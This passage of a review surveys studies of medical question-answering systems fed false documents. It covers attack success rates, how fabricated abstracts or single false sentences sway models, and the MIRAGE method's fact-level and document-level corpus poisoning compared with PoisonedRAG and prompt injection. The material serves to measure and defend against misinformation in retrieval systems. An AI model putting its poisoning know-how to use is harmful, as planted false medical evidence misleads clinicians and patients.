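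Llama's win appears to be an arithmetic error. The four ASR values in its column (0.598, 0.706, 0.590 and 0.658) average 0.638, which would put Llama last. Averaging the other columns the same way puts Gemma first, at 0.627, but the best and worst models differ by only about one percentage point, which hardly supports a ranking. Bondarenko and Viehweger themselves concluded that they could not name a most robust model. Later studies count misled answers in still other ways, which a later section compares.

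### Telling the model to trust its context

The prompt in the 2024 test instructed the models to assume that the context was accurate, which makes the result hard to interpret. A model that could answer correctly on its own but repeats a false passage might have been misled by the passage, or it might just have followed the instruction. Separating the two explanations would have required running the same false passages again without the instruction.

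Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, made almost exactly this comparison, though with news questions instead of medical ones. Their baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and, where the two conflicted, give the answer it believed correct. A second prompt gave the passage priority. The false passages were the same in both cases. On 902 questions about events from December 2025 to April 2026, which the models had not learned about in training, passage priority raised the share of planted answers adopted in all five models tested:

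| Model | Baseline prompt | Passage given priority |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.3% | 97.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1% | 97.0% |

Most of these increases are small because the models had almost no knowledge of their own that could conflict with the passage. Models can answer many BioASQ questions unaided, so a closer parallel is Lai and Huang's set of 1,827 questions about events from 2020 to early 2024, before the models' training ended. On this set, they tested passage priority only together with a request to check whether the passage was reliable. The rate of planted answers still rose from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini and from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1. In one example, o4-mini could correctly name Joe Biden's December 2020 pick to run the US health department. It kept the right answer when given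 a false passage under the baseline prompt, but gave the false answer when the prompt told it to prioritize the passage.

If the instruction has a similar effect on BioASQ questions, it could explain a large part of the fall that Bondarenko and Viehweger measured, but results from news questions can't show how large. Lai and Huang also presented each passage alone and without a source, and used one Gemini model both to write the passages and to judge the answers. Their prompts differed in wording as well as in which source came first, so some of the effect may come from phrasing.

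Lai and Huang also tried the opposite instruction, warning the model that the passage might be misleading and telling it to put its own knowledge first. On the older events, this recovered between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that passage priority had displaced, and accuracy with true passages changed by less than a percentage point. On the recent events, which o4-mini knew little about, it still adopted 75.2% of the planted answers. A similar problem arises in medicine, where systems search the literature partly because new findings are missing from the model's training. A model told to prefer its own knowledge may therefore give outdated advice.

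*Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 on 618 yes/no questions from BioASQ and on questions from three other medical sets. GPT-4o made small edits to retrieved documents so that they supported wrong answers to related sub-questions. The prompt warned that some documents might contain factual errors and asked the model to find them before answering. The models still often accepted the false content, and they generally answered the main question better as the share of sound documents rose. GPT-3.5 flagged the most errors but gave the least accurate answers, so spotting an error and getting the answer right seem to be partly separate skills.

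The 2024 prompt is still realistic. Developers commonly tell a model to stick to the retrieved text because this reduces hallucinations, and Bal and Puhan's pipeline does the same. The test fairly represents how a system under that instruction behaves when everything it retrieves is false. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do if it were allowed to disagree with the text.

### What skipping retrieval leaves out

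Giving the model the context directly allows clean comparisons, because any change in the answer must come from the text. It also makes both the good and the bad conditions extreme.

Experts had selected the correct snippets as relevant to each question. With these snippets, GPT-4o-mini answered 95% of the yes/no questions correctly. In Ngo and colleagues' test, the same model worked from 20 documents retrieved from a specialist medical collection. It answered 90.5% correctly, up from 82.9% without retrieval. The two studies used different questions and prompts, but the comparison suggests that tests with "perfect" context overstate how accurate the model would be with ordinary search results.

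The false context is just as far from ordinary use. In a working system, a misleading document first has to rank among the top results, and it then usually shares the prompt with genuine abstracts that contradict it. The 2024 test skipped retrieval and gave the model nothing that contradicted the false text. The accuracy of 0.17 is therefore an estimate for questions where false content already dominates the evidence, not for the full range of questions clinicians would ask after a bad paper enters PubMed. Experiments with mixed evidence, described later, come closer to measuring accuracy in ordinary use.

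All four models have also been superseded. By November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis were using Mistral Large 3, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5.5 in their experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) and other studies have since tested other models with false health evidence, and the next section covers the newer results. The 2024 scores therefore describe only how small and mid-sized models of that year behaved.

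### Accidental errors and overconfidence

Bad data includes false context written to mislead, as well as the typing errors and honest mistakes found in ordinary records. Reeves and Dong (2025), in *Robustness of Question Answering Systems in the Biomedical Domain*, tested typing errors and factual errors using PubMed articles and questions from Task 12b, the 2024 round of BioASQ's question-answering contest.

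The researchers compared RAG with fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on examples from a particular field. If those examples contain bad data, correcting the source afterwards doesn't fix the model, just as with training-data poisoning. But one bad example among thousands may have little effect on a fine-tuned model, while one bad document in a prompt can determine the answer.

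Reeves and Dong found that RAG did better in some scenarios and fine-tuning in others, so switching from one to the other is not a general solution to unreliable literature.

When asked how confident they were, the models tended to be overconfident, particularly when the context was inconsistent or wrong. For clinicians, this may matter more than the error itself, because they are less likely to check an answer stated with 90% confidence than one stated with doubt.

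Later work suggests that the weakness persists. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) examines systems that search the literature only when the model's confidence appears low. It evaluates confidence signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. On MedXpertQA, a set of hard medical questions, the signals scored close to 0.5. Five correction methods raised AUROC by at most 0.001, to 0.507, and the best policy was to search every time.

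Confidence scores can also rank answers fairly well and still be too high. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports a good AUROC of 0.884 on claims in model-written biographies, yet stated confidence averaged 0.83 for false claims and 0.92 for supported ones. Only five claims were false, so these numbers are rough. Neither study planted false documents, and a convincing false abstract could worsen overconfidence by appearing to support a wrong answer.

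Reeves and Dong then tried using a language model to correct errors in the data. The model had limited success, and they concluded that the task needs more advanced correction techniques.

In the arthritis question, almost any model can correct an abstract that reads "rheumatiod arthritis", because the misspelling is visible in the text. If the abstract says that three men have the disease for every woman, nothing in the text shows that the ratio is wrong, so a correcting model must already know the true ratio or look it up elsewhere. If it knows the ratio, the system hardly needed the abstract. If it doesn't, it may leave the error in place or "correct" a true but unexpected statement.

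## How newer models respond to a misleading medical document

Newer models have much more medical knowledge than those in the 2024 BioASQ test. *From Small to Large* (2026) finds that the best current models, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, clearly match experts on medical licensing questions, though not on every other set of medical questions. But this knowledge only weakly protects them against false text. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often dropped correct answers when given a single false document or even a single false sentence.

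### One question, one document

In September 2025, Amirshahi and colleagues published a test of six models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 32-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek's R1 series, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Each of the 49 questions asks whether a treatment works. They come from TREC, NIST's series of contests for search systems, and 22 are about COVID-19 and 27 about other health topics.

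TREC's assessors had labelled real web pages and news articles for each question as "helpful" if they agreed with the medical consensus and "harmful" if they contradicted it. Amirshahi and colleagues added false documents that language models had written for an earlier study. Some are rewordings of harmful pages, some are helpful pages with the facts reversed, and some were written from scratch to support the wrong answer.

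Each prompt contained one question and one document, so the model had no other document to compare it with. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether the answer agreed with the medical truth. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, usually agreed with Gemini's judgments (Cohen's kappa was 0.90 for COVID-19 and 0.82 for general health, where 1 is perfect agreement). The table gives the percentage of answers to neutrally worded questions that agreed with the truth.

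| Document in the prompt | GPT-5, general health | Range of six models, general health | GPT-5, COVID-19 | Range of six models, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 63.0–88.9 | 86.3 | 86.3–95.3 |
| Helpful, human-written | 98.7 | 92.6–98.7 | 94.8 | 91.2–95.3 |
| Harmful, human-written | 43.4 | 33.7–43.4 | 80.2 | 57.9–80.2 |
| Harmful page, reworded by a model | 55.9 | 52.4–60.7 | 90.7 | 68.5–90.7 |
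| Helpful page with facts reversed | 37.1 | 27.9–38.0 | 82.9 | 64.3–82.9 |
| Fabricated from scratch | 2.6 | 0.4–4.4 | 31.1 | 14.5–31.1 |

GPT-5 answered 22 of the 27 general health questions correctly on its own. When it was given a fabricated document, only 6 of its 229 answers were correct. Some of the other 223 may have taken no clear side rather than endorsing the false claim.

In the general health set, harmful web pages did more damage in their original form than after a model had reworded them. Amirshahi and colleagues think the fabricated documents were so effective because they didn't have to follow an existing text and could be more fluent and confident. It may also matter that a document written to support one wrong answer addresses the question directly, while a real web page may mention the treatment only in passing. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. For a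 bad source that someone actually published, 43.4% is probably a better guide than 2.6%, although it comes from web pages rather than journal abstracts.

The question sets are small, so each question counts for 3.7 percentage points in the general health set and 4.5 in the COVID-19 set. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's unaided score on general health runs from 66.7% to 96.3%. The intervals for scores with documents are much narrower, such as 0.9% to 4.8% for fabricated documents, but they match what one would get by treating all 229 answers as independent. They are probably too narrow, because each question was paired with about eight documents. The fall from 82% to 3% is too large for this uncertainty to explain, but the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 on harmful pages, 43.4% against 37.7%, could easily be due to chance.

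### Why COVID-19 questions fared better

False documents did less damage on COVID-19 questions in all six models. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers put special effort into training their models to resist misinformation about COVID-19 and gave less attention to topics such as duct tape for warts or toothpaste for pimples.

They didn't test this explanation, and others fit too. Models may have been trained on so much accurate text about COVID-19 treatments that a misleading document is less likely to change their answers, even without special safety training. The harmful COVID-19 pages may also have been less convincing, because TREC took them from news articles from the early months of the pandemic and took its general health pages from a broad crawl of the web. This difference in sources can't explain the gap with fabricated documents, though, because a model wrote those from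 the question alone.

A simple difference in knowledge doesn't explain the results well either. GPT-4.1 scored slightly higher on general health than on COVID-19 without a document (88.9% against 86.3%), but much lower with a fabricated one (4.4% against 19.2%). Two models can answer the same number of questions correctly without a document but differ in how easily a misleading one changes their answers, and the same may be true of one model on two topics.

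### Questions that presuppose an answer

People often put their own beliefs into a question. Amirshahi and colleagues wrote two more versions of each question, one assuming the right answer and one assuming the wrong one. With no document, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5% of the general health questions correctly when the wording assumed the right answer, 88.9% when it was neutral, and 66.7% when it assumed the wrong answer. With a helpful document, it answered 93.0% correctly even when the wording assumed the wrong answer.

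When the models were given a harmful page, a wrong assumption lowered their scores further. GPT-4.1 scored 50.9% with the right assumption and 32.6% with the wrong one, while the DeepSeek model scored 53.1% and 22.9%. A clinician who half believes a false claim and then retrieves a paper that supports it is therefore especially likely to get a wrong answer.

Amirshahi and colleagues state that the question wordings rank in the same order across models and datasets, but their results contain exceptions. On COVID-19 questions with harmful pages, GPT-5 did best with neutral wording, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did best when the question assumed the wrong answer (71.2%, against 67.0% when it assumed the right one). These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

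In some versions of the question the user mentions a doctor's advice, and in others the user expresses doubt. Which wording matches the right answer depends on whether the treatment works, so the scores can't separate the effect of an assumption from the effect of citing a doctor. The team also chose the documents in advance, whereas in a working system a loaded question might change what the retriever finds.

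### MedMisBench: one false sentence

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used far more questions and much less false text. Its 10,932 multiple-choice questions come from five existing sets, which range from medical exams to stages of a patient's care. In the main test, the model receives each question with one false sentence that supports a particular wrong option. Gemini 3 Flash wrote these sentences after a filter removed questions that didn't suit this method.

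The team tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for 11 configurations. With a misleading document, average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. The ASR, here the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, averaged 51.5%. In 45.4% of initially correct cases, the model switched to the option that the false sentence supported, so most of the new errors came from adopting the false claim and few from general confusion.

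In a second test, the model received a true sentence supporting the right option along with false sentences supporting all the others. The table shows the results of both tests as percentages, using the higher reasoning setting for models with two.

| Model | Accuracy, nothing added | Accuracy, one false sentence | ASR, one false sentence | ASR, true and false sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3 | 53.0 | 36.1 | 4.2 |
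| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6 | 47.5 | 39.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6 | 37.2 | 54.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6 | 30.6 | 59.4 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5 | 29.9 | 65.0 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0 | 27.1 | 65.1 | 41.1 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7 | 22.2 | 65.1 | 52.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest without help, but it was among the models most often misled by the document. MedGemma, which Google built for medicine, was no better at resisting it. When the prompt also included the correct information, the strongest commercial models kept most of their correct answers, but MedGemma still lost about half of its.

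More reasoning didn't reliably reduce ASR. It lowered GPT-5.4's ASR from 39.6% to 36.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 42.6% to 39.9%. But it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 61.7% to 65.0% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though Flash-Lite's unaided accuracy improved. When a model starts from a false premise, longer reasoning may only strengthen its argument for the wrong answer.

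Gemini 3.1 Pro's ASR barely changed when Zhou and colleagues replaced the false sentences, which a Gemini model had written, with new ones written by GPT-5.4. On the 600 questions they used for this test, the ASR was 63.8% with the original sentences and 63.0% with the new ones. This suggests that the original sentences were not especially effective against Gemini models.

A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 of the items. They judged that in 84.3% of them the official answer was still the best one even with the false sentence, and that in 73.0% the sentence was clearly false. Some of the "misled" answers may therefore be defensible. The panel also rated the models' responses, and in 34 of the 89 cases (38.2%) the model gave a wrong answer, relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. But at least 75 of the 89 responses were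 wrong, a far higher share than in the full test, so 38.2% is closer to the rate among misled answers than among all answers.

A sentence added to an exam question is a poor imitation of a retrieved paper because it has no title, authors or methods. The facts in an exam question are also assumed to be true, so a model might reasonably treat the added sentence as part of the case. This could make the ASR higher than it would be for a document clearly marked as a search result, but the benchmark doesn't include that comparison.

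### False evidence and a bare false answer

A false abstract both supplies made-up findings and points to a conclusion. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) tested these separately on 8,627 of the MedMisBench questions. For the arthritis question, false evidence would be a sentence giving a ratio of three men to one woman, while a bare false answer would state only that "men" is correct.

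Each model answered every question five times: with nothing added, with false evidence, with true evidence, with a bare false answer, and with a bare true answer. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which each model chose the wrong option that the false text supported.

| Model | Nothing added | False evidence | Bare false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 12.0 | 62.8 | 73.4 |
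| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1 | 42.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2 | 21.5 | 48.6 |

All three models followed a bare false answer more often than false evidence, and the gap was widest for GPT-5.4, the strongest of them. Its accuracy fell from 78.1% to 65.3% with false evidence and to 44.0% with a bare false answer. So a text doesn't need plausible medical content to mislead a model. The comparison isn't quite even, because a bare answer names the option, while false evidence requires the model to work out which option the claim supports, which some claims may not make clear.

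Linzmayer and Elhadad also found much less harm from false evidence than Zhou and colleagues did with the same model. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort lost 19.3% of its initially correct answers, while the loss in Zhou and colleagues' MedMisBench results for the same three question sets works out to about 37%. The model's unaided accuracy differed by less than four percentage points between the two studies on each set. The two teams worded their prompts differently, and other settings may also have differed, so an attack success rate can apparently double or halve for reasons that have little to do with the model's medical knowledge.

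#### What the reader of an answer can see

For 1,153 of the questions, an LLM judge (GPT-4.1) checked whether the model's output mentioned the false text. GPT-5.4's final answers left out the false evidence 52% of the time and the bare false answer 87% of the time. Only 2% of the answers that left out the evidence had adopted the wrong option, compared with 61% of those that left out the bare answer. So when false evidence misled GPT-5.4, its answer usually mentioned the false claim, and a careful reader could find it. The judge counted a claim as mentioned even if the model presented it as its own knowledge, so the reader might still not know where it came from.

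The two open models also show their reasoning, and the judge found the false text mentioned there much more often. Linzmayer and Elhadad also used a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, as a monitor to detect misled answers. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of unaffected answers, it caught 78% of gpt-oss-120b's misled answers when it read the reasoning, but at most 32% of any model's when it read the final answers. The 78% is probably too high because the researchers used the same data to write the monitor's instructions.

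#### When the false text takes effect

To find out when false text changes the reasoning, Linzmayer and Elhadad selected 40 cases in which the DeepSeek model reached the planted answer without mentioning the false text. They cut off each chain of reasoning at several points. For each cut, they gave the model the original question without the false text, followed by the reasoning up to that point, and had it finish the answer 30 times. If the model still reached the planted answer, the false text had already influenced the reasoning before the cut.

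The typical chance of the planted answer reached 50% about a third of the way through the reasoning (0.35 of its length) when the document gave false evidence, but only at 0.72 when it gave a bare answer. False evidence seems to change how the model reasons about the case, while a bare answer mainly affects the conclusion. This interpretation is tentative because all 40 cases come from one small model and the researchers had no comparison with normal reasoning, in which a model may also settle on its answer late.

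### What is missing for the newest models

The newest models in these two tests, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, came out in February and March 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. Recent studies address related questions but do not show how these newer models respond to a misleading medical document. For *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to help build and check misleading passages on non-medical subjects, but tested only smaller open models. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) includes leading commercial models, but it examines sources that disagree. Overall, the models it tested mistook 34.9% of substantive conflicts for merely apparent ones.

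Another study used drug advertisements, which are persuasive but not necessarily false. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. Adding a clearly labelled advertisement raised the share of responses that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%.

GPT-5.4 resisted false evidence better than the older or smaller models in the same tests, which is somewhat encouraging, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, from the same period, did not. Newer models therefore can't be assumed to resist false evidence better and need to be tested individually.

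### Why models adopt false evidence

Researchers have offered three main explanations for why misleading documents affect models' answers. Models may follow whatever text they are given, give more weight to text that appears authoritative, or lack firm medical knowledge. The experiments isolate the effect of the apparent source fairly well. They also show that models abandon correct answers, but not exactly why. None of them varies the strength of a model's knowledge of a medical fact while keeping the false text the same.

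#### Deference to the text

The best evidence that models defer to a misleading document comes from questions they can answer correctly on their own. Wang and colleagues gave six open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, a false passage for each question they had answered correctly without help. The models switched to the passage's wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. The prompt didn't tell them to trust the passage, so the instruction that complicates the 2024 BioASQ result can't explain the switching. However, the models had to answer with a single letter and no visible reasoning, which left little room to revise an answer.

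Wang and colleagues also tried passages that were true but concerned the wrong year, place or subject. These passages produced the same wrong answers in 29.3% of cases. When the researchers asked whether such a passage applied to the question, the models correctly answered no 62.4% of the time, but even then they gave the passage's answer to 20.3% of the questions. In medicine, a sound trial in children might similarly mislead a model answering a question about adults.

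Lai and Huang's comparison of instructions, described earlier, suggests that deference depends partly on the prompt. The MedMisBench results partly support this. A warning that the added context might be false lowered the ASR of three models by 10.1 to 14.0 percentage points, but most of the problem remained. Letting Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web helped much more, cutting its ASR from 81.5% to 16.1% on the hardest question set, which has only 93 questions. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still had an ASR of 40.7% with search. Search may help more because it can give a model grounds for rejecting a particular claim, while a warning is only an instruction to be suspicious.

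#### Apparent authority

Zhou and colleagues attributed some false sentences to a patient and some to an official source such as a guideline, and gave others no source. Average ASR was 18.5% for patients, 69.5% for official sources and 65.2% for no source. The pattern remained when they swapped the sources on a subset of questions, which is good evidence that the source itself matters.

The results are weaker evidence that models especially trust authority, because the large difference is between sentences attributed to patients and all others. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 was misled more often by sentences with no source (55.1%) than by official ones (47.1%), as was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro was misled more often by official sentences (94.1%) than by those with no source (84.6%). Linzmayer and Elhadad found an effect of authority when models answered without reasoning. An official source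 raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the planted option by 71 percentage points, compared with 53 for no source and 4 for a patient.

This scepticism towards patients won't help much with the medical literature, because a retrieved abstract looks like a published source.

Differences in attributed source also make types of falsehood harder to compare. In MedMisBench, invented exceptions to treatment rules had an average ASR of 64.1%, and irrelevant details 20.9%. But in the part of the benchmark that Linzmayer and Elhadad used, 787 of the 952 sentences with irrelevant details were attributed to patients, compared with 360 of the 1,703 with invented exceptions. This imbalance must be part of the reason irrelevant details appear weaker.

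#### Weak prior knowledge

A model is more easily misled by a false paper when it has only weakly learned the right answer. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) cites earlier work linking a model's choice between context and memory to how prominent the subject was in its training data. The COVID-19 results fit this idea, as do the differences between MedMisBench's question sets. Average ASR rose from 46.4% on a set where the models got 79.5% right unaided, to 57.6% where they got 48.7% right, and to 74.9% where they got 21.3% right.

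Part of that pattern may come from lucky guesses, which are more common among correct answers to hard questions and easier to change. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured this instability by asking the DeepSeek model the same questions again with nothing added. It changed 20.5% of its initially correct answers to wrong ones, compared with 73.9% when given false evidence. Chance therefore accounts for a noticeable share of that model's changed answers, but far from all of them.

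Models that know more are not always harder to mislead, as Gemini 3.1 Pro shows. To separate the effect of knowledge from other influences, researchers would need to test one model with false documents of equal quality about facts it knows well, barely knows and doesn't know. Without such a test, it is reasonable to expect models to be misled more often about rare diseases and new drugs, because their training data contains less about them.

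## Targeting one fact or a whole document: two evaluations on BioASQ

In the experiments described so far, researchers either checked whether a retriever would return a misleading document or put the false text directly into a model's prompt. Tailun Chen, Yu He and colleagues ran both stages together on BioASQ in *MIRAGE*, which they released in December 2025 and presented in November 2026 at CCS, a computer security conference. (An older benchmark for medical RAG systems is also called MIRAGE but is unrelated.)

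In the BioASQ experiment, each misleading document was built to change either the answer about one chosen fact (the fact-level target) or the answers about many facts in a source document (the document-level target). Documents aimed at one fact misled the system about three times as often. This ratio is calculated from the paper's tables, which report retrieval and the effect on answers separately.

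### How the two targets are defined

Chen and colleagues start from a genuine document and break its content into separate facts. Each fact f that they want to change has a false counterpart, f′. In slightly simplified notation, two quantities describe what happens when someone asks a question q after a misleading document d has entered the evidence base:

R(q, d) = 1 if d is among the top k documents retrieved for q, and 0 otherwise

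A(q, f′, d) = 1 if the system's answer supports the false claim f′, and 0 otherwise

The product R × A equals 1 only if the retriever returns the document and the answer adopts its claim. For the fact-level target, success is the average of this product over Q(f), the range of questions that people might ask about the chosen fact:

S_fact(d) = E_{q ~ Q(f)} [ R(q, d) × A(q, f′, d) ]

The document-level target has m facts, f₁ to f_m. The same average is taken for each fact, and then the m results are averaged:

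S_doc(d) = (1/m) × Σᵢ E_{q ~ Q(fᵢ)} [ R(q, d) × A(q, fᵢ′, d) ]

If m is 1, the two formulas are the same.

To illustrate the difference, suppose an abstract reports a six-week trial in which office workers took a 20-minute walk every day. It has four findings: the walkers fell asleep sooner, their total sleep stayed the same, they felt less drowsy in the afternoon, and morning and evening walks worked equally well.

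A fact-level document might change only the finding about falling asleep, and the researchers would then ask only about that finding. Suppose they ask ten questions, the retriever returns the document for eight, and six of those eight answers adopt the false claim. The score is 6/10, or 0.6.

A document-level document changes all four findings, and the researchers ask ten questions about each. The results might look like this:

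| Finding | Questions | Document retrieved | False claim adopted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling asleep | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total sleep | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Afternoon drowsiness | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Morning or evening walks | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All four | 40 | 16 | 8 | 0.2 |

This document does fairly well on its main finding, but the other three pull its average down to 0.2.

Either score can also be split into two rates:

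end-to-end success rate = retrieval success rate × ASR among retrieved cases

In the table, that is 16/40 × 8/16 = 0.2. The split works only if the ASR excludes questions for which the retriever missed the document, so an ASR of 50% here means 8 of 16 answers, although the researchers asked 40 questions.

### The BioASQ experiment

The BioASQ evaluations used 4,012 questions and a collection of about 40,100 documents averaging 1,484 characters. The team ran 1,000 trials for each target. In each trial, they picked a source abstract, made a misleading version of it, added only this version to the collection, and asked a question. They then removed it so that it couldn't affect later trials.

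The retriever, Alibaba's open embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B, passed the top five documents to GPT-4o mini, which wrote the answer. The instructions told the model to ground its answer in the documents, but not to assume that they were accurate, as Bondarenko and Viehweger's had.

A second model, GPT-5 mini, judged the answers. It was instructed to count an answer as misled only if it was wrong and reflected the misleading document. A later section covers how far LLM judges can be trusted.

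The team's method for making the documents had no access to the retriever, the answering model, the rest of the collection or the BioASQ question used in the trial. Instead, it used questions that a language model predicted users would ask. At the fact level, the method started from the correct answer to the BioASQ question, which indicated the fact that the question would concern. At the document level, it started from only the source document and had to cover questions about anything in it. Some of the difference in results comes from the extra information available at the fact level.

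The document-level experiment also asked only one BioASQ question per trial, although its formula averages over many facts in one document. The published rate is therefore an average over 1,000 documents, each tested once. It measures how often a document misled the system on one question about its subject, but not whether the same document could mislead it on several. Some questions may have concerned a detail that the misleading version left unchanged.

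### What the published success rates count

The retriever returned the misleading document in 75.7% of trials at the fact level and 40.2% at the document level. The attack success rate (ASR) was 78.34% at the fact level and 46.77% at the document level.

These ASRs are shares of the trials in which the retriever returned the document, not of all questions. The tables mark the ASR as undefined for methods whose documents were never retrieved, whereas a rate based on all trials would be zero. The fact-level ASR of 78.34% also can't be a share of 1,000 trials, because that would mean 783.4 misled answers, but it matches 593 out of 757. The document-level figure matches 188 out of 402.

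The end-to-end rates follow from a short calculation:

Fact level: 0.757 × 0.7834 = 0.593, or 59.3% of all trials

Document level: 0.402 × 0.4677 = 0.188, or 18.8% of all trials

The fact-level rate is about 3.2 times the document-level rate because retrieval was 1.9 times as frequent and adoption 1.7 times as frequent, and the two ratios multiply. Each rate is based on 1,000 trials, so the 95% margins of error are about three percentage points for the fact-level rate and two for the document-level rate, and chance can't explain the gap.

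One table in the paper, which shows results as the team adds the parts of its method one at a time, lists the judge's ASR for the complete method as 70.54%. The other tables list the judge's ASR as 78.34% and give 70.54% as the result of a different measure, so the two figures were probably swapped by mistake. If 70.54% were right, the fact-level rate would be 53.4% and the ratio 2.8.

#### A near tie that isn't one

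The team compared its documents with those made by six other methods. The table shows the four methods that had any success, with all figures as percentages and end-to-end rates calculated in the same way. PoisonedRAG, PARADOX and CorpusPoisoning rely on planted content, while the prompt-injection method plants commands, which is a different problem.

| Method | Fact level: retrieved | Fact level: ASR | Fact level: end to end | Document level: retrieved | Document level: ASR | Document level: end to end |
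|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MIRAGE* | 75.7 | 78.34 | 59.3 | 40.2 | 46.77 | 18.8 |
| PoisonedRAG | 69.6 | 56.32 | 39.2 | 32.2 | 26.40 | 8.5 |
| PARADOX | 38.8 | 64.95 | 25.2 | 13.3 | 45.11 | 6.0 |
| CorpusPoisoning | 66.0 | 37.58 | 24.8 | 48.9 | 14.93 | 7.3 |
| Prompt injection | 59.6 | 38.93 | 23.2 | 33.8 | 25.44 | 8.6 |

PARADOX has a document-level ASR of 45.11%, close to the 46.77% for the team's own method. But the retriever returned PARADOX's documents in only 133 of the 1,000 trials, and they misled the answer in 60 of those. Its end-to-end rate is therefore 6.0%, the lowest of the five and about a third of the 18.8% for the team's method.

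Even the near tie in ASR means little. With only 133 cases, the margin of error for PARADOX is more than eight percentage points. The two ASRs also cover different questions, because each leaves out the trials in which that method's document wasn't retrieved. The 133 PARADOX documents that were retrieved may have matched their questions unusually well, which could have made them more persuasive.

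Retrieval rates alone can be just as misleading. CorpusPoisoning's documents had the highest retrieval rate at the document level, 48.9%, but the model seldom adopted their claims.

The comparison may be unfair to some of these methods. Several were designed for an attacker who knows the exact question or has access to the retriever, but Chen and colleagues gave them only the anticipated questions their own method used. Giving every method the same information is reasonable, but it probably lowered the scores of these methods.

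### Why whole documents did worse

Every method in the table did worse at the document level, by a factor of 2.7 to 4.6, so the gap is not specific to one way of writing misleading documents.

Part of the explanation is that a document about several things is a weaker match for a question about one of them. A simplified model shows the effect. Suppose a document's embedding were just the sum of m directions, one for each finding, all of equal length. Suppose also that any two of these directions have a cosine similarity of c, and that a question about one finding points in the same direction as that finding. Then

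similarity(question, document) = √[(1 + (m − 1)c) / m]

The similarity is 1 for a document with a single finding. With c = 0.2, it drops to 0.77 for two findings and 0.63 for four. Real embeddings are not simple sums, but it is still hard to represent many subjects in one position.

The genuine abstract covers the same findings and has the same disadvantage, so the misleading version won't necessarily rank below it. But abstracts that deal mainly with the point in question can outrank both, and only five are retrieved. In Xian and colleagues' experiment, extra content had almost no effect on the retrieval of a planted document, but those documents were made to match one known question. Whoever writes a document-level misleading abstract has to make it match questions about all its findings without knowing exactly what any of those questions will be.

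Chen and colleagues checked how closely their anticipated questions matched the BioASQ questions. The average cosine similarity between a BioASQ question and the questions anticipated for that trial was 0.82 at the fact level and 0.69 at the document level, compared with 0.43 and 0.45 for the closest set from any other trial. The document-level questions were clearly on the right subject but less precisely targeted. This is only indirect evidence of how well the documents matched, because the check compared questions with questions.

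Weaker retrieval accounts for only part of the gap, since the model also adopted false claims less often once it had the document. Everything in a fact-level document can support a single wrong answer, whereas a document-level document spreads its false claims over several findings and has no fixed wrong answer to a given question. The claim that matters may get only half a sentence. If a clinician asked whether morning walks work better than evening ones, the misleading abstract about office workers might cover falling asleep in detail but include very little about timing, so the model could answer from the other four documents.

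In a separate run, the team had GPT-4o mini pick one of the five documents and answer from that alone. When the misleading document was among the five, the model picked it in 70.54% of fact-level trials but only 25.12% of document-level trials. Picking at random would give 20%, so the document-level rate was only slightly above chance. Yet in the main run, where the model could combine documents, the judge counted 46.77% of answers as misled. A document can apparently affect the answer even if the model wouldn't pick it as its only source, although the two runs also used different instructions.

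#### The gap in other settings

The same study covers two non-medical datasets, and the gap was larger in both. For questions about company financial reports, the end-to-end rate was about 95.5% at the fact level and 17.3% at the document level. For questions about world events, it was 74.8% and 15.7%.

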